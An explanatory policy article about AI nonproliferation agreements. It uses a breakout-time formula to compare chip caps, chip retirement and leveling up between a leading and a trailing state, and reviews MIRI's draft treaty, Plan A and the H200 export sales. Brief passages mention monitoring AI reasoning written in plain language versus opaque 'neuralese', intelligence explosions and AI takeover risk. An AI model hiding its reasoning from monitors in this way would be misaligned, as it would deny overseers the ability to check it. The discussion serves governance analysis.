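# Narrowing unequal AI breakout margins with unequal caps, chip retirement and consolidated compute

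## Breakout time and the problem of unequal chip stocks

Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several international agreements to limit how powerful an AI system any state or company may build. Most respond to concern about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which its builders might fail to control or might turn against their rivals. To enforce such a limit, inspectors need something they can count. The computers that train advanced AI are large, expensive and hard to make, so they are easier to count than software, which can be copied in seconds, or ideas, which researchers carry in their heads. The proposed agreements therefore rely largely on controlling hardware, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes in its comparison of eight proposals.

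The United States has several times as much AI computing capacity as China, and no other country comes close to either. If both signed the same limits and one later cheated, the United States could finish a forbidden system sooner than China could, perhaps before anyone could stop it. The same limits would therefore protect China less than the United States. Negotiators could narrow this gap by setting tighter limits for the larger holder, retiring or destroying chips, halting production, or moving chips into facilities that other states can watch or help to control. How much each measure helps depends on how many chips a cheating state could still use and how long it would need to finish a forbidden system with them.

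### Chips and training runs

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialized for training or running AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organization Epoch AI.

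Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Large training runs need many chips because one chip would take centuries. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 320 years to do the same training. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, linked by fast networks so that they behave like one machine. OpenAI's GPT-4 required about 25,000 chips,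 and a single leading model could require millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

These machines sit in industrial facilities. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It is modest by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents there.

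### What a breakout is

If states agree that nobody may train an AI model above a certain size, a breakout is an attempt by one party to build a forbidden system before others can stop it. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where a country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more.

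AI chips are more awkward than centrifuges in that the same chips can both train models and run them for paying customers. A state may therefore hold millions of them for lawful purposes. It could break out by switching chips it already has from this work to a training run, without building or buying anything.

For AI, breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the finished system. Response time is the time other parties need to detect a breakout and stop it. That includes the slow human parts: an analyst notices a change at a data center, governments argue over whether the evidence is good enough, and leaders choose between protest, sanctions and force. Both clocks start at the decision to break out, and the difference between them is the breakout margin:

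breakout margin = breakout time − response time

If the margin is positive, other states can act before the system is built, and a government that expects to be stopped has less reason to attempt a breakout. If the margin is negative, the breakout succeeds because the system is finished before other states can act.

Breakout time itself follows from a simple formula:

breakout time = preparation time + C / (N × p × u)

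C is the training compute that the forbidden system requires, in total FLOP. N is the number of chips working on it, in H100-equivalents. p is the speed of one chip, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100, and u is the share of that speed which the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so u is always well below 100 percent. Dividing C by the product of N, p and u gives the length of the run in seconds, and dividing by 86,400 converts that to days. Preparation time covers work done before training starts, such as collecting data and clearing customers off the machines. The formula leaves out better algorithms, the skill of the staff and existing model weights, any of which could let a state reach the same capability with less training.

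### Two states, ten to one

In a hypothetical example, State A has 10 million H100-equivalents and State B has 1 million. Training a dangerous system requires 10^28 FLOP, about 2,500 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, preparation takes no time, and the rest of the world needs 60 days to respond. These numbers are illustrative.

State A's chips together perform 10^7 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^21. At that speed, 10^28 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. State B has a tenth of the chips, so it needs ten times as long, about 293 days. Subtracting the 60-day response time gives State A a breakout margin of about −31 days and State B a margin of about +233 days.

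So State A could finish its system a month before anyone stopped it, while State B would still have nearly eight months of training left when the response came. Under a treaty with identical rules for both, only State B would have to rely on the other's good faith, which is a serious defect in an agreement between rivals. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust each other and that each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. On these numbers, verification would satisfy State B only if it also helped to cut the response time from 60 days to under 29. Otherwise State B could detect the breakout and still be unable to stop it in time.

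The alternative is to slow State A's breakout. State A's margin reaches zero when its breakout takes 60 days, at a stock of about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. With fewer chips than that, it could not finish its breakout before the response.

The 29 days is a fast case, though, because it requires State A to put every chip it owns on one training run. In reality, the chips would be of different designs, spread across many buildings and busy with other work. Ten million H100-equivalents would fill eight or nine sites the size of Colossus 2. If State A could use only a quarter of its stock for the run, its breakout would take 117 days and its margin would be a comfortable +57 days. A realistic preparation time would also add days to both states' breakouts. The formula depends on how many chips a state can use in a single run, which inspectors may find harder to judge than how many it owns.

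The choice of 10^28 FLOP matters even more. Scher and colleagues say plainly that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. With everything else in the example unchanged, a tenfold error in either direction gives a different strategic problem:

| Training compute needed | State A: breakout time | State A: margin | State B: breakout time | State B: margin |
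|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 days | −57 days | 29 days | −31 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 29 days | −31 days | 293 days | +233 days |
| 10^29 FLOP | 293 days | +233 days | 2,926 days | +2,866 days |

At 10^27 FLOP either state could break out successfully, and at 10^29 neither could. State A could succeed where State B would fail only between about 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The top of that range is ten times the bottom because State A has ten times the chips, so the range would narrow if the two stocks were closer in size.

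The compute required for dangerous capabilities is also unlikely to stay constant. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis of enforcement on the possibility that it falls over time. In the example, an agreement might begin when neither state could complete a breakout before a response, then enter a period when only State A could, and finally one when both could. Making the chip stocks more equal would shorten the middle period but would not address the last, which calls for fewer chips on both sides or a faster response.

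### How many chips states have

The real gap between the United States and China is of the same order as the gap in the invented example. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. A Taiwanese news account of the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but relies on weaker models. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, put the world total at the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese owners had 1.12 million. The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch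 AI separately estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including them raises China's total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate, of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. Neither the ownership count nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers foreign chips that Chinese customers rent through the cloud. The figures available for other regions are mostly projections. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of global compute, China 15 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. Converting chip totals for use in the formula above is also approximate, because Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed where it can, while the formula uses 16-bit speed. The totals also go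 out of date quickly, since world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the entire stock attributed to Chinese owners at the end of 2025.

### Two blueprints

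In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a full draft of an agreement by Scher and colleagues. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also locate existing chips, track new ones, check how their owners use them and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The formula shows why the draft controls chips as well as training runs. State A's full stock would pass 10^24 FLOP in about four minutes and State B's in 42 minutes, whereas 16 H100s would need five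 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that had published the widely read forecast *AI 2027* the year before. It is a year-by-year scenario, explicitly presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the project, describes the core of the deal: joint control over the supply of new chips, shared knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centers that each side can audit. Unlike MIRI's draft, which would hold AI development back until it can proceed safely, Plan A would let it continue under a common ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments would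 raise at the same rate and at the same time.

The AI Futures Project expects that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a state which hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The size of the original stock matters here too. If each of the invented states hid 1.5 percent of its chips, State B would need 53 years to complete a run of 10^28 FLOP, and State A would need a little over five. The comparison is loose because a single training run is a simpler goal than a decisive advantage, but it is a reason to consider the number of chips a state could hide as well as the percentage.

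## Leveling down and leveling up

Negotiators can close the gap between State A and State B by shrinking the larger stock of chips or by letting the smaller one grow. *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a version of the second approach, although it seems perverse in an agreement meant to limit AI. For part of 2026, the United States also sold China chips that it had previously withheld. Whether either approach helps depends on what the treaty tries to make equal.

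### What negotiators could equalize

Chip stocks are the obvious thing to equalize because inspectors can count them, but equal stocks give two states equal breakout times only if both use their chips equally well. Suppose each holds 4.9 million H100-equivalents, but State A's chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed and State B's only 30 percent. State A would need 60 days to break out and State B would need 80. Better algorithms would create a similar gap, since a state that can reach the forbidden capability with half the computation finishes in half the time.

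Equal breakout times need not produce equal margins, because the rest of the world may take longer to stop one state than the other. Suppose both states need 60 days to break out. State A has a free press and talkative engineers, so others could stop it within 45 days, while stopping the more secretive State B could take 75. State A's margin is then +15 days and State B's is −15. To equalize the margins, the treaty would have to allow State B fewer chips than State A, in effect penalizing it for its secrecy. State B could regain some of those chips by letting inspectors in.

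Negotiators could also drop equality and require only that every state's margin stay above a safe floor. The floor should be at least zero, and cautious negotiators would add some days to allow for errors in the estimates. With a 30-day floor and a 60-day response time, every breakout must take at least 90 days, so no state could hold more than about 3.25 million H100-equivalents. Below that ceiling, states' stocks could differ by any amount.

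With the original assumptions of the example, the options compare as follows:

| Option | State A's chips | State B's chips | State A's margin | State B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 million | 1 million | −31 days | +233 days |
| Raise State B to State A's level | 10 million | 10 million | −31 days | −31 days |
| Move 4.5 million chips from A to B | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | −7 days | −7 days |
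| Cut State A until its margin is zero | 4.9 million | 1 million | 0 days | +233 days |
| Cut State A to the 30-day floor | 3.25 million | 1 million | +30 days | +233 days |
| Cut State A to State B's level | 1 million | 1 million | +233 days | +233 days |

Raising State B to 10 million chips equalizes stocks, breakout times and margins, but it leaves the world worse off because two states instead of one could then finish a breakout before anyone stopped them. Dividing the existing chips evenly would still leave both states with margins of minus one week. Cutting State A to State B's level is very safe but requires State A to give up 90 percent of its chips. It would have to give up only about 51 percent to bring its margin to zero, or about two-thirds to reach the 30-day floor. State B would not have to give up any chips in either of those two cases, and under the 30-day floor it could more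 than triple its stock.

A floor is therefore the less demanding way to prevent a successful breakout, but it requires the parties to agree on how much training compute is dangerous, which nobody knows. If the true figure were 10^27 FLOP, a state with 3.25 million chips could break out in nine days. A parity rule needs no such estimate, so two governments that disagree about the danger can still agree to hold the same number of chips, though that number may be far too high.

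### The case for leveling up

The political argument for leveling up is that the trailing state may reject a deal that keeps it behind. Identical limits on training would leave State B with a tenth of State A's chips, and limits on new chips could make that gap permanent. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject a deal that enshrined American superiority. If so, a rising allowance for State B would remove its main reason to refuse.

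This is an outsider's view of Beijing, however, and another commentator in the same survey expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, leveling up would shift the grievance from Beijing to Washington. Mowshowitz doubts that even a wise and cooperative American government could concede equality without getting a great deal in return, but adds that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure to reach them was strong enough.

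Parity would give State B some protection. Suppose State B discovers State A's breakout on day 10 and immediately starts a training run. With the original stocks, it would finish about nine months after State A. With equal stocks, it would finish ten days after. State A might not think a ten-day lead is worth the risk, so parity could deter a breakout even when both margins are negative. But if deterrence failed, both states would have forbidden systems within ten days of each other, which is the race the agreement exists to prevent.

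Leveling up also spares State A from scrapping chips. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, cutting State A to parity would destroy about $280 billion worth of chips, and cutting it until its margin is zero would destroy about $160 billion worth. Governments and companies would find such losses hard to accept. With leveling up, somebody would still have to pay the same $280 billion for State B's nine million additional chips, almost half as many as the world had at the end of 2025, but the money would buy machines that can do useful work.

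The most technical argument is that spare compute lets developers build AI in ways that are easier to supervise but need more computation for the same result. AI researchers call the extra computation a safety tax. For example, a large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language is easier to monitor than a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The research organization Forethought, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, calls the option to use such methods a big advantage of adding compute, though it criticizes the plan on other grounds.

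A safety tax is a greater burden for the state with fewer chips. Suppose the treaty permits a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train by an opaque method and ten times as much by a transparent one. State A could train the transparent version in about three days, while State B would need 29. Extra chips would make it easier for State B to choose the safer, transparent method.

### Shorter breakouts and more chips to track

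If lawful projects use safer methods that take ten times the computation strictly needed, a state that breaks out can switch to a less safe method and use the whole surplus to move faster. The extra chips that make compliance practical therefore also shorten a breakout, unless inspectors or physical controls can prevent the state from redirecting them.

In the example, leveling up cuts State B's breakout time from 293 days to 29 without slowing State A's breakout, which was already too fast. The world would then have to watch two states closely instead of one and stop either of them within a month. It would have to watch even more states if other countries demanded the same allowance. Forethought raises this as a separate objection to Plan A, which would increase both the number of projects capable of a dangerously fast advance and the speed at which each could make it.

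More chips also make inspection harder. If inspectors can account for 98.5 percent of State B's original million chips, 15,000 are missing. If State B has 10 million, inspectors must account for 99.85 percent to keep the missing number at 15,000. New chips should be easier to track than old ones because inspectors can register them at the factory. The extra burden therefore depends on who makes the chips and whether the factories are open to inspection. A larger lawful stock also makes a hidden one less significant, since lawful projects would stay further ahead of a secret one. But that lead would help little if a few tens of thousands of chips are dangerous in their own right.

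### The H200 sales

The United States has already tried a limited form of leveling up, for commercial reasons and without an arms agreement. It introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. But after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow NVIDIA to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but about the same processing speed, so each one counts as roughly one H100-equivalent.

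The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, put this into law on January 15, 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications case by case instead of presuming they will deny them. The change covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely.

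The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If such a cap covered every chip, and Chinese buyers used all of it, China would receive one new chip for every two that went to American users. But the actual cap applies to each product separately, and only to older designs. American companies can buy NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in any quantity, while the presumption of denial still applies to their sale to China.

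The sales were never meant to create parity. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. In the bureau's press release, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, justified the sales as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The hope was that Chinese companies would keep building on American chips. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the United States had still not settled whether it aimed to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it developed.

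On paper, the policy could have changed the balance considerably. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. That would have nearly doubled China's stock at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In the example, a million more chips would cut State B's breakout time from 293 days to 146 and its margin from +233 days to +86. State B still could not break out before the response, so moderate leveling up need not be dangerous in itself.

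In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, but the Chinese government restricted imports. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved them selectively, sometimes on condition that buyers also purchase domestic chips in a ratio of 70 to 30, and cautioned companies against foreign chips unless they strictly needed them.

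Beijing relaxed a little in the summer, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Adding 20,000 chips to State B's stock would shorten its breakout by less than six days.

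Sales then picked up, and NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $31,000 per chip, that would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, though actual prices may have been quite different. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress said NVIDIA was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

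The episode suggests that a trailing state may not welcome every increase in its chips. China was short of compute but still limited its purchases, because dependence on American suppliers would have left it exposed to a halt like the one in November. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales did not appear to change China's drive to make its own chips, and that Beijing may have treated them as a stopgap while its factories expanded. A treaty that promised State B more chips would have to guarantee the supply or allow State B to make them itself.

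Direct sales are also a poor way to level up if the aim is to keep breakouts slow. Tang and Tran warn that American officials can do little to check how Chinese companies use chips once they are in China, where shell companies can hide the real owner and buyers can pass chips on. Rented cloud computing is easier to supervise because the provider already meters its customers' use and can cut them off. If Chinese companies buy chips instead of renting them, foreign companies can no longer switch off that part of China's computing capacity.

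### Plan A's case for more compute

Plan A would narrow the gap through growth, without requiring anyone to cut compute. According to Forethought, the scenario starts with 80 percent of the world's compute in the United States, 8 percent in China and 12 percent elsewhere. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent, so the American lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. The world total grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040, so the American stock would grow more than 4,000-fold and the Chinese stock about 25,000-fold.

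Rebalancing is only one reason for so much growth. The AI Futures Project also wants AI to keep improving slowly during the deal, because more capable systems could do much of the research needed to make superintelligence safe. It prefers that this improvement come from more hardware rather than better software, because governments can watch and guard data centers, while algorithms leak and a secret project could run them on a few hidden chips. That risk matters especially under Plan A, which would make most AI research public. The added compute would also offset the efficiency lost by using methods that are easier to supervise.

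The AI Futures Project recognizes the danger that the deal could collapse after years of construction, leaving the racing states with far more compute than they had at the start. Forethought and the project both call this surplus "dry tinder". Their main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. The project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion taking a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and as little as a day if it failed in 2040.

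The breakout formula, which covers only a single training run, gives an even sharper result. With a hundred times as many chips, State A would finish its 10^28 FLOP run in seven hours and State B in three days. Detection, diplomacy and sanctions could not plausibly happen fast enough to keep State A's margin positive. The parties would need to prepare a response that took only hours before the chips were switched on.

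Plan A would address this by making the new compute easy to destroy. Each government would put its new data centers where the other could reach them. If the deal broke down, the governments would destroy the centers and fall back on stored chips. These reserves would match the shares each side held before the deal, so China's gain would last only as long as the agreement did. Forethought calculates that destroying the centers would cut China's compute from about half of America's back to a tenth. China would therefore have a reason to hesitate before ending the deal, even if it caught the United States cheating.

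If neither side destroyed anything, the United States would be the one with grounds to object. China would enter the race with far more chips relative to the United States than it has now, and with access to the same published algorithms. Forethought fears that China could then win outright, which it thinks would probably put a single dictator in control of the world. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but it would prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance. That preference directly conflicts with the argument that China will sign only if the balance changes.

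### Restricting compute and letting software advance

Forethought describes the alternative of banning new AI chips and new chip factories, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would avoid a buildup of chips that could fuel a sudden jump in capabilities. However, developers would have less compute for safer, compute-intensive methods, and new algorithms could leak to secret projects. Developers could reduce leaks by tightening security, and by favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or on specialized hardware that secret projects would lack.

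The choice depends largely on how the agreement is likely to fail. In the discussion attached to Mowshowitz's survey, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 percent chance that its deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project builds AI at the level of top human experts by then without being detected. Extra chips make a collapse more dangerous, while leaked software mainly helps secret projects. By these estimates, collapse deserves more attention, but the 10 percent estimate applies only if Plan A has already slowed software progress. The chance of a successful secret project would presumably be higher under the alternative plan.

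Forethought adds that the extra risk from dry tinder depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion altogether, Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to prevent. Forethought is unsure which plan is safer overall but leans toward starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse: governments could build more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

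However, a freeze on new chips would not narrow the existing gap. State A's margin would stay negative, and improving software would eventually push State B's below zero too. To keep both margins positive, the parties would have to cut existing chip stocks as well as stop production, and State A would have to start cutting first.

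## Lower caps for the state with more chips

To make State A cut first, negotiators must decide what to count and how low to set State A's cap. If they count the wrong thing, State A could comply fully and still break out as fast as before.

### What a cap can limit

A treaty could cap the chips a state owns, the chips it has switched on, the chips in any one cluster, or the compute in any one training run. Published proposals mostly cap training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which prohibit runs above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also limit processing speed, to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s.

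A cap on training runs limits developers who comply with it, but it cannot slow a breakout, because a breakout is a run that ignores the cap and State A would still have 10 million chips. A cap on cluster size is only a little better, because State A could keep its chips in a thousand clusters of 10,000 each and connect them once it decided to cheat. Long-distance links would probably slow the run somewhat, but developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centers are used to train one model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

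A cap on ownership slows a breakout directly because it leaves the state with fewer chips. In the example, the dangerous run takes about 293 million chip-days (chips multiplied by days), so State A would need 97.5 days with 3 million chips.

A cap on how many chips a state may run works as well as a cap on ownership only if the idle chips are slow to restart. Suppose State A owns 10 million chips but may run only 3 million, and inspectors seal the rest. If State A can restart the sealed chips immediately, its breakout still takes 29 days. If restarting them takes 30 days, while the other 3 million begin the run, the breakout takes 50 days, which is still too fast for a 60-day response. The restart would have to take about 44 days to bring State A's margin to zero. Broken seals would alert other states early, which might shorten the response. State A would accept this cap more readily than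 a cap on ownership because it could keep its chips, but letting it keep them gives State B less protection.

### Common ceilings, ratios and separate ceilings

The simplest asymmetric cap is the same ceiling for both states, set at a level that only the leader exceeds. If nobody may own more than 3 million chips, State A must give up 7 million and State B nothing. A treaty could instead fix a ratio, such as two chips for State A to every one for State B, or give each state its own ceiling.

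These rules have different effects when one state is harder to stop, as a secretive State B might be. Suppose other countries would need 120 days to stop State B but still only 60 to stop State A. The number of chips that leaves a state with a given margin is then:

chips allowed = 293 million chip-days / (response time + desired margin)

For a margin of about 37 days, State A could have 3 million chips and State B about 1.86 million. State A's breakout would take about 97 days and State B's about 157.

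| Rule | State A's limit | State B's limit | State A's margin at its limit | State B's margin at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | 3 million | 3 million | +37 days | −22 days |
| Two-to-one ratio | 3 million | 1.5 million | +37 days | +75 days |
| Separate ceilings | 3 million | 1.86 million | +37 days | +37 days |

Under the common ceiling, State B could buy another 2 million chips, stay within the rules and break out successfully. The two-to-one ratio prevents this only because State A's total is low. Stocks of 10 million and 5 million chips would also meet the ratio, but both margins would be negative. A ratio fixes only the parties' relative positions, so a ceiling is also needed to keep either from breaking out.

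Like the margin floor, separate ceilings depend on an estimate of the dangerous amount of compute. If the true figure were half the estimate, State A's margin would fall to −11 days and State B's to −41. If it were twice the estimate, State B would have the safer margin. The figure is also likely to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that it has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate both margins would be negative within a year, so the ceilings would have to keep falling unless the treaty also slowed research.

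### Who gains from unequal ceilings

This reasoning favors whichever state is easier to stop. It encourages State B to admit inspectors, and it also gives State A an argument for keeping 61 percent more chips than State B.

State B could make the same argument against State A. An open society with a large economy, many allies and nuclear weapons may be easy to watch but very hard to coerce. If State A took 120 days to stop and State B took 60, their ceilings would swap. More than a million chips would depend on an estimate that nobody can check, because it is based on secret intelligence capabilities and how quickly foreign leaders would act. Each side would have a reason to exaggerate how long it needs to stop the other. State A could neglect its monitoring of State B, then cite its own slow response as grounds for a lower ceiling for State B.

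Secrecy is also a poor sign that a state intends to cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describe a trade-off in monitoring, where the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal where to strike. In an article on nuclear weapons, the defense website 19FortyFive argues that China has resisted transparency partly because its small arsenal left it vulnerable to a first strike. A weaker state may therefore hide its data centers out of fear, and a formula that penalizes this with a smaller allowance would weaken it further.

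Permanently unequal caps cause resentment even when they are calculated correctly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses this problem for a proposed agreement on chip exports. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, and they could say the same of the chip agreement. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might well resent the agreement. A common cap avoids much of this objection because every state has the same legal right to chips, even if few could afford to reach the cap.

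Unequal terms can also be stricter for the leading state. Scher and Thiergart imagine an extreme case in the 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is slow. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States because China has so little compute to monitor. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

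### Counting unlike chips

Caps on the number of chips would favor the state with better chips. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million. The ratio is about three to one, but the gap in computing power is wider because American chips are faster. Measuring the caps in H100-equivalents would correct for speed, but not fully for number format, memory or networking, which also affect how long a training run takes.

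Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years, while the assumptions in this example give five. They assume that the chips use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and achieve 50 percent of their rated speed instead of 40. Under their assumptions, State A's 3 million chips would need 39 days for the dangerous run instead of 97, and its margin would be −21 days.

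Scher and colleagues partly account for number formats by scoring chips on Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, so designers can't hide a chip's speed by using an unusual format. But developers could still learn to train with shorter numbers, which would speed up a breakout without raising the state's total score.

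Memory and networking determine how much of its rated speed a chip achieves. Suppose a company designs a chip with half the rated speed of an H100, but with enough memory and fast enough connections to achieve 60 percent of its rated speed in training. Each one counts as half an H100-equivalent, so State A may own 6 million of them under its cap. Its breakout would take 65 days, and its margin would shrink from 37 days to five. A cap based on rated speed would give companies in both countries a reason to make such chips.

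One defense is to score chips on more than one measure. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a cluster exceeds the limit for unmonitored use if it has either more processing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Negotiators could apply the same test to national totals and count each chip by whichever measure gave the higher score. The H200 would count as more than one H100-equivalent because it has more memory. The rule would still need regular revision, and each revision would change how many chips the parties could keep. The draft lets the head of its technical body change some limits immediately for security reasons, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless a council approves them, and the United States and China each have a veto on that council. Either country could use its veto to protect a loophole it had designed its chips around.

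### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to limit rival forces by unequal totals. It capped the total displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside) of each country's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that governments then saw as the measure of naval power. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives long-run limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3, and the ratio between the United States and Japan was close to the one between State A's and State B's separate ceilings.

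The United States gave up the most. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 15 ships under construction and 15 older ones, totaling 846,000 tons. In return, he asked Britain to give up 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), which puts the final American sacrifice at 771,000 tons. Half the ships Hughes offered were unfinished, so much of the sacrifice was a lead the country did not yet have. A state might similarly find it easier to cancel chip orders than to switch off working chips.

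The totals also required bargaining over individual ships. Japan wanted to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise let the United States complete two ships that were over 90 percent finished and let Britain, which had no battleships under construction, build two new ones. In exchange, all three navies agreed to scrap more old ships. The treaty also let Britain keep 580,450 tons at first and the United States 500,650. The parties thus considered the ships' age and quality as well as their weight.

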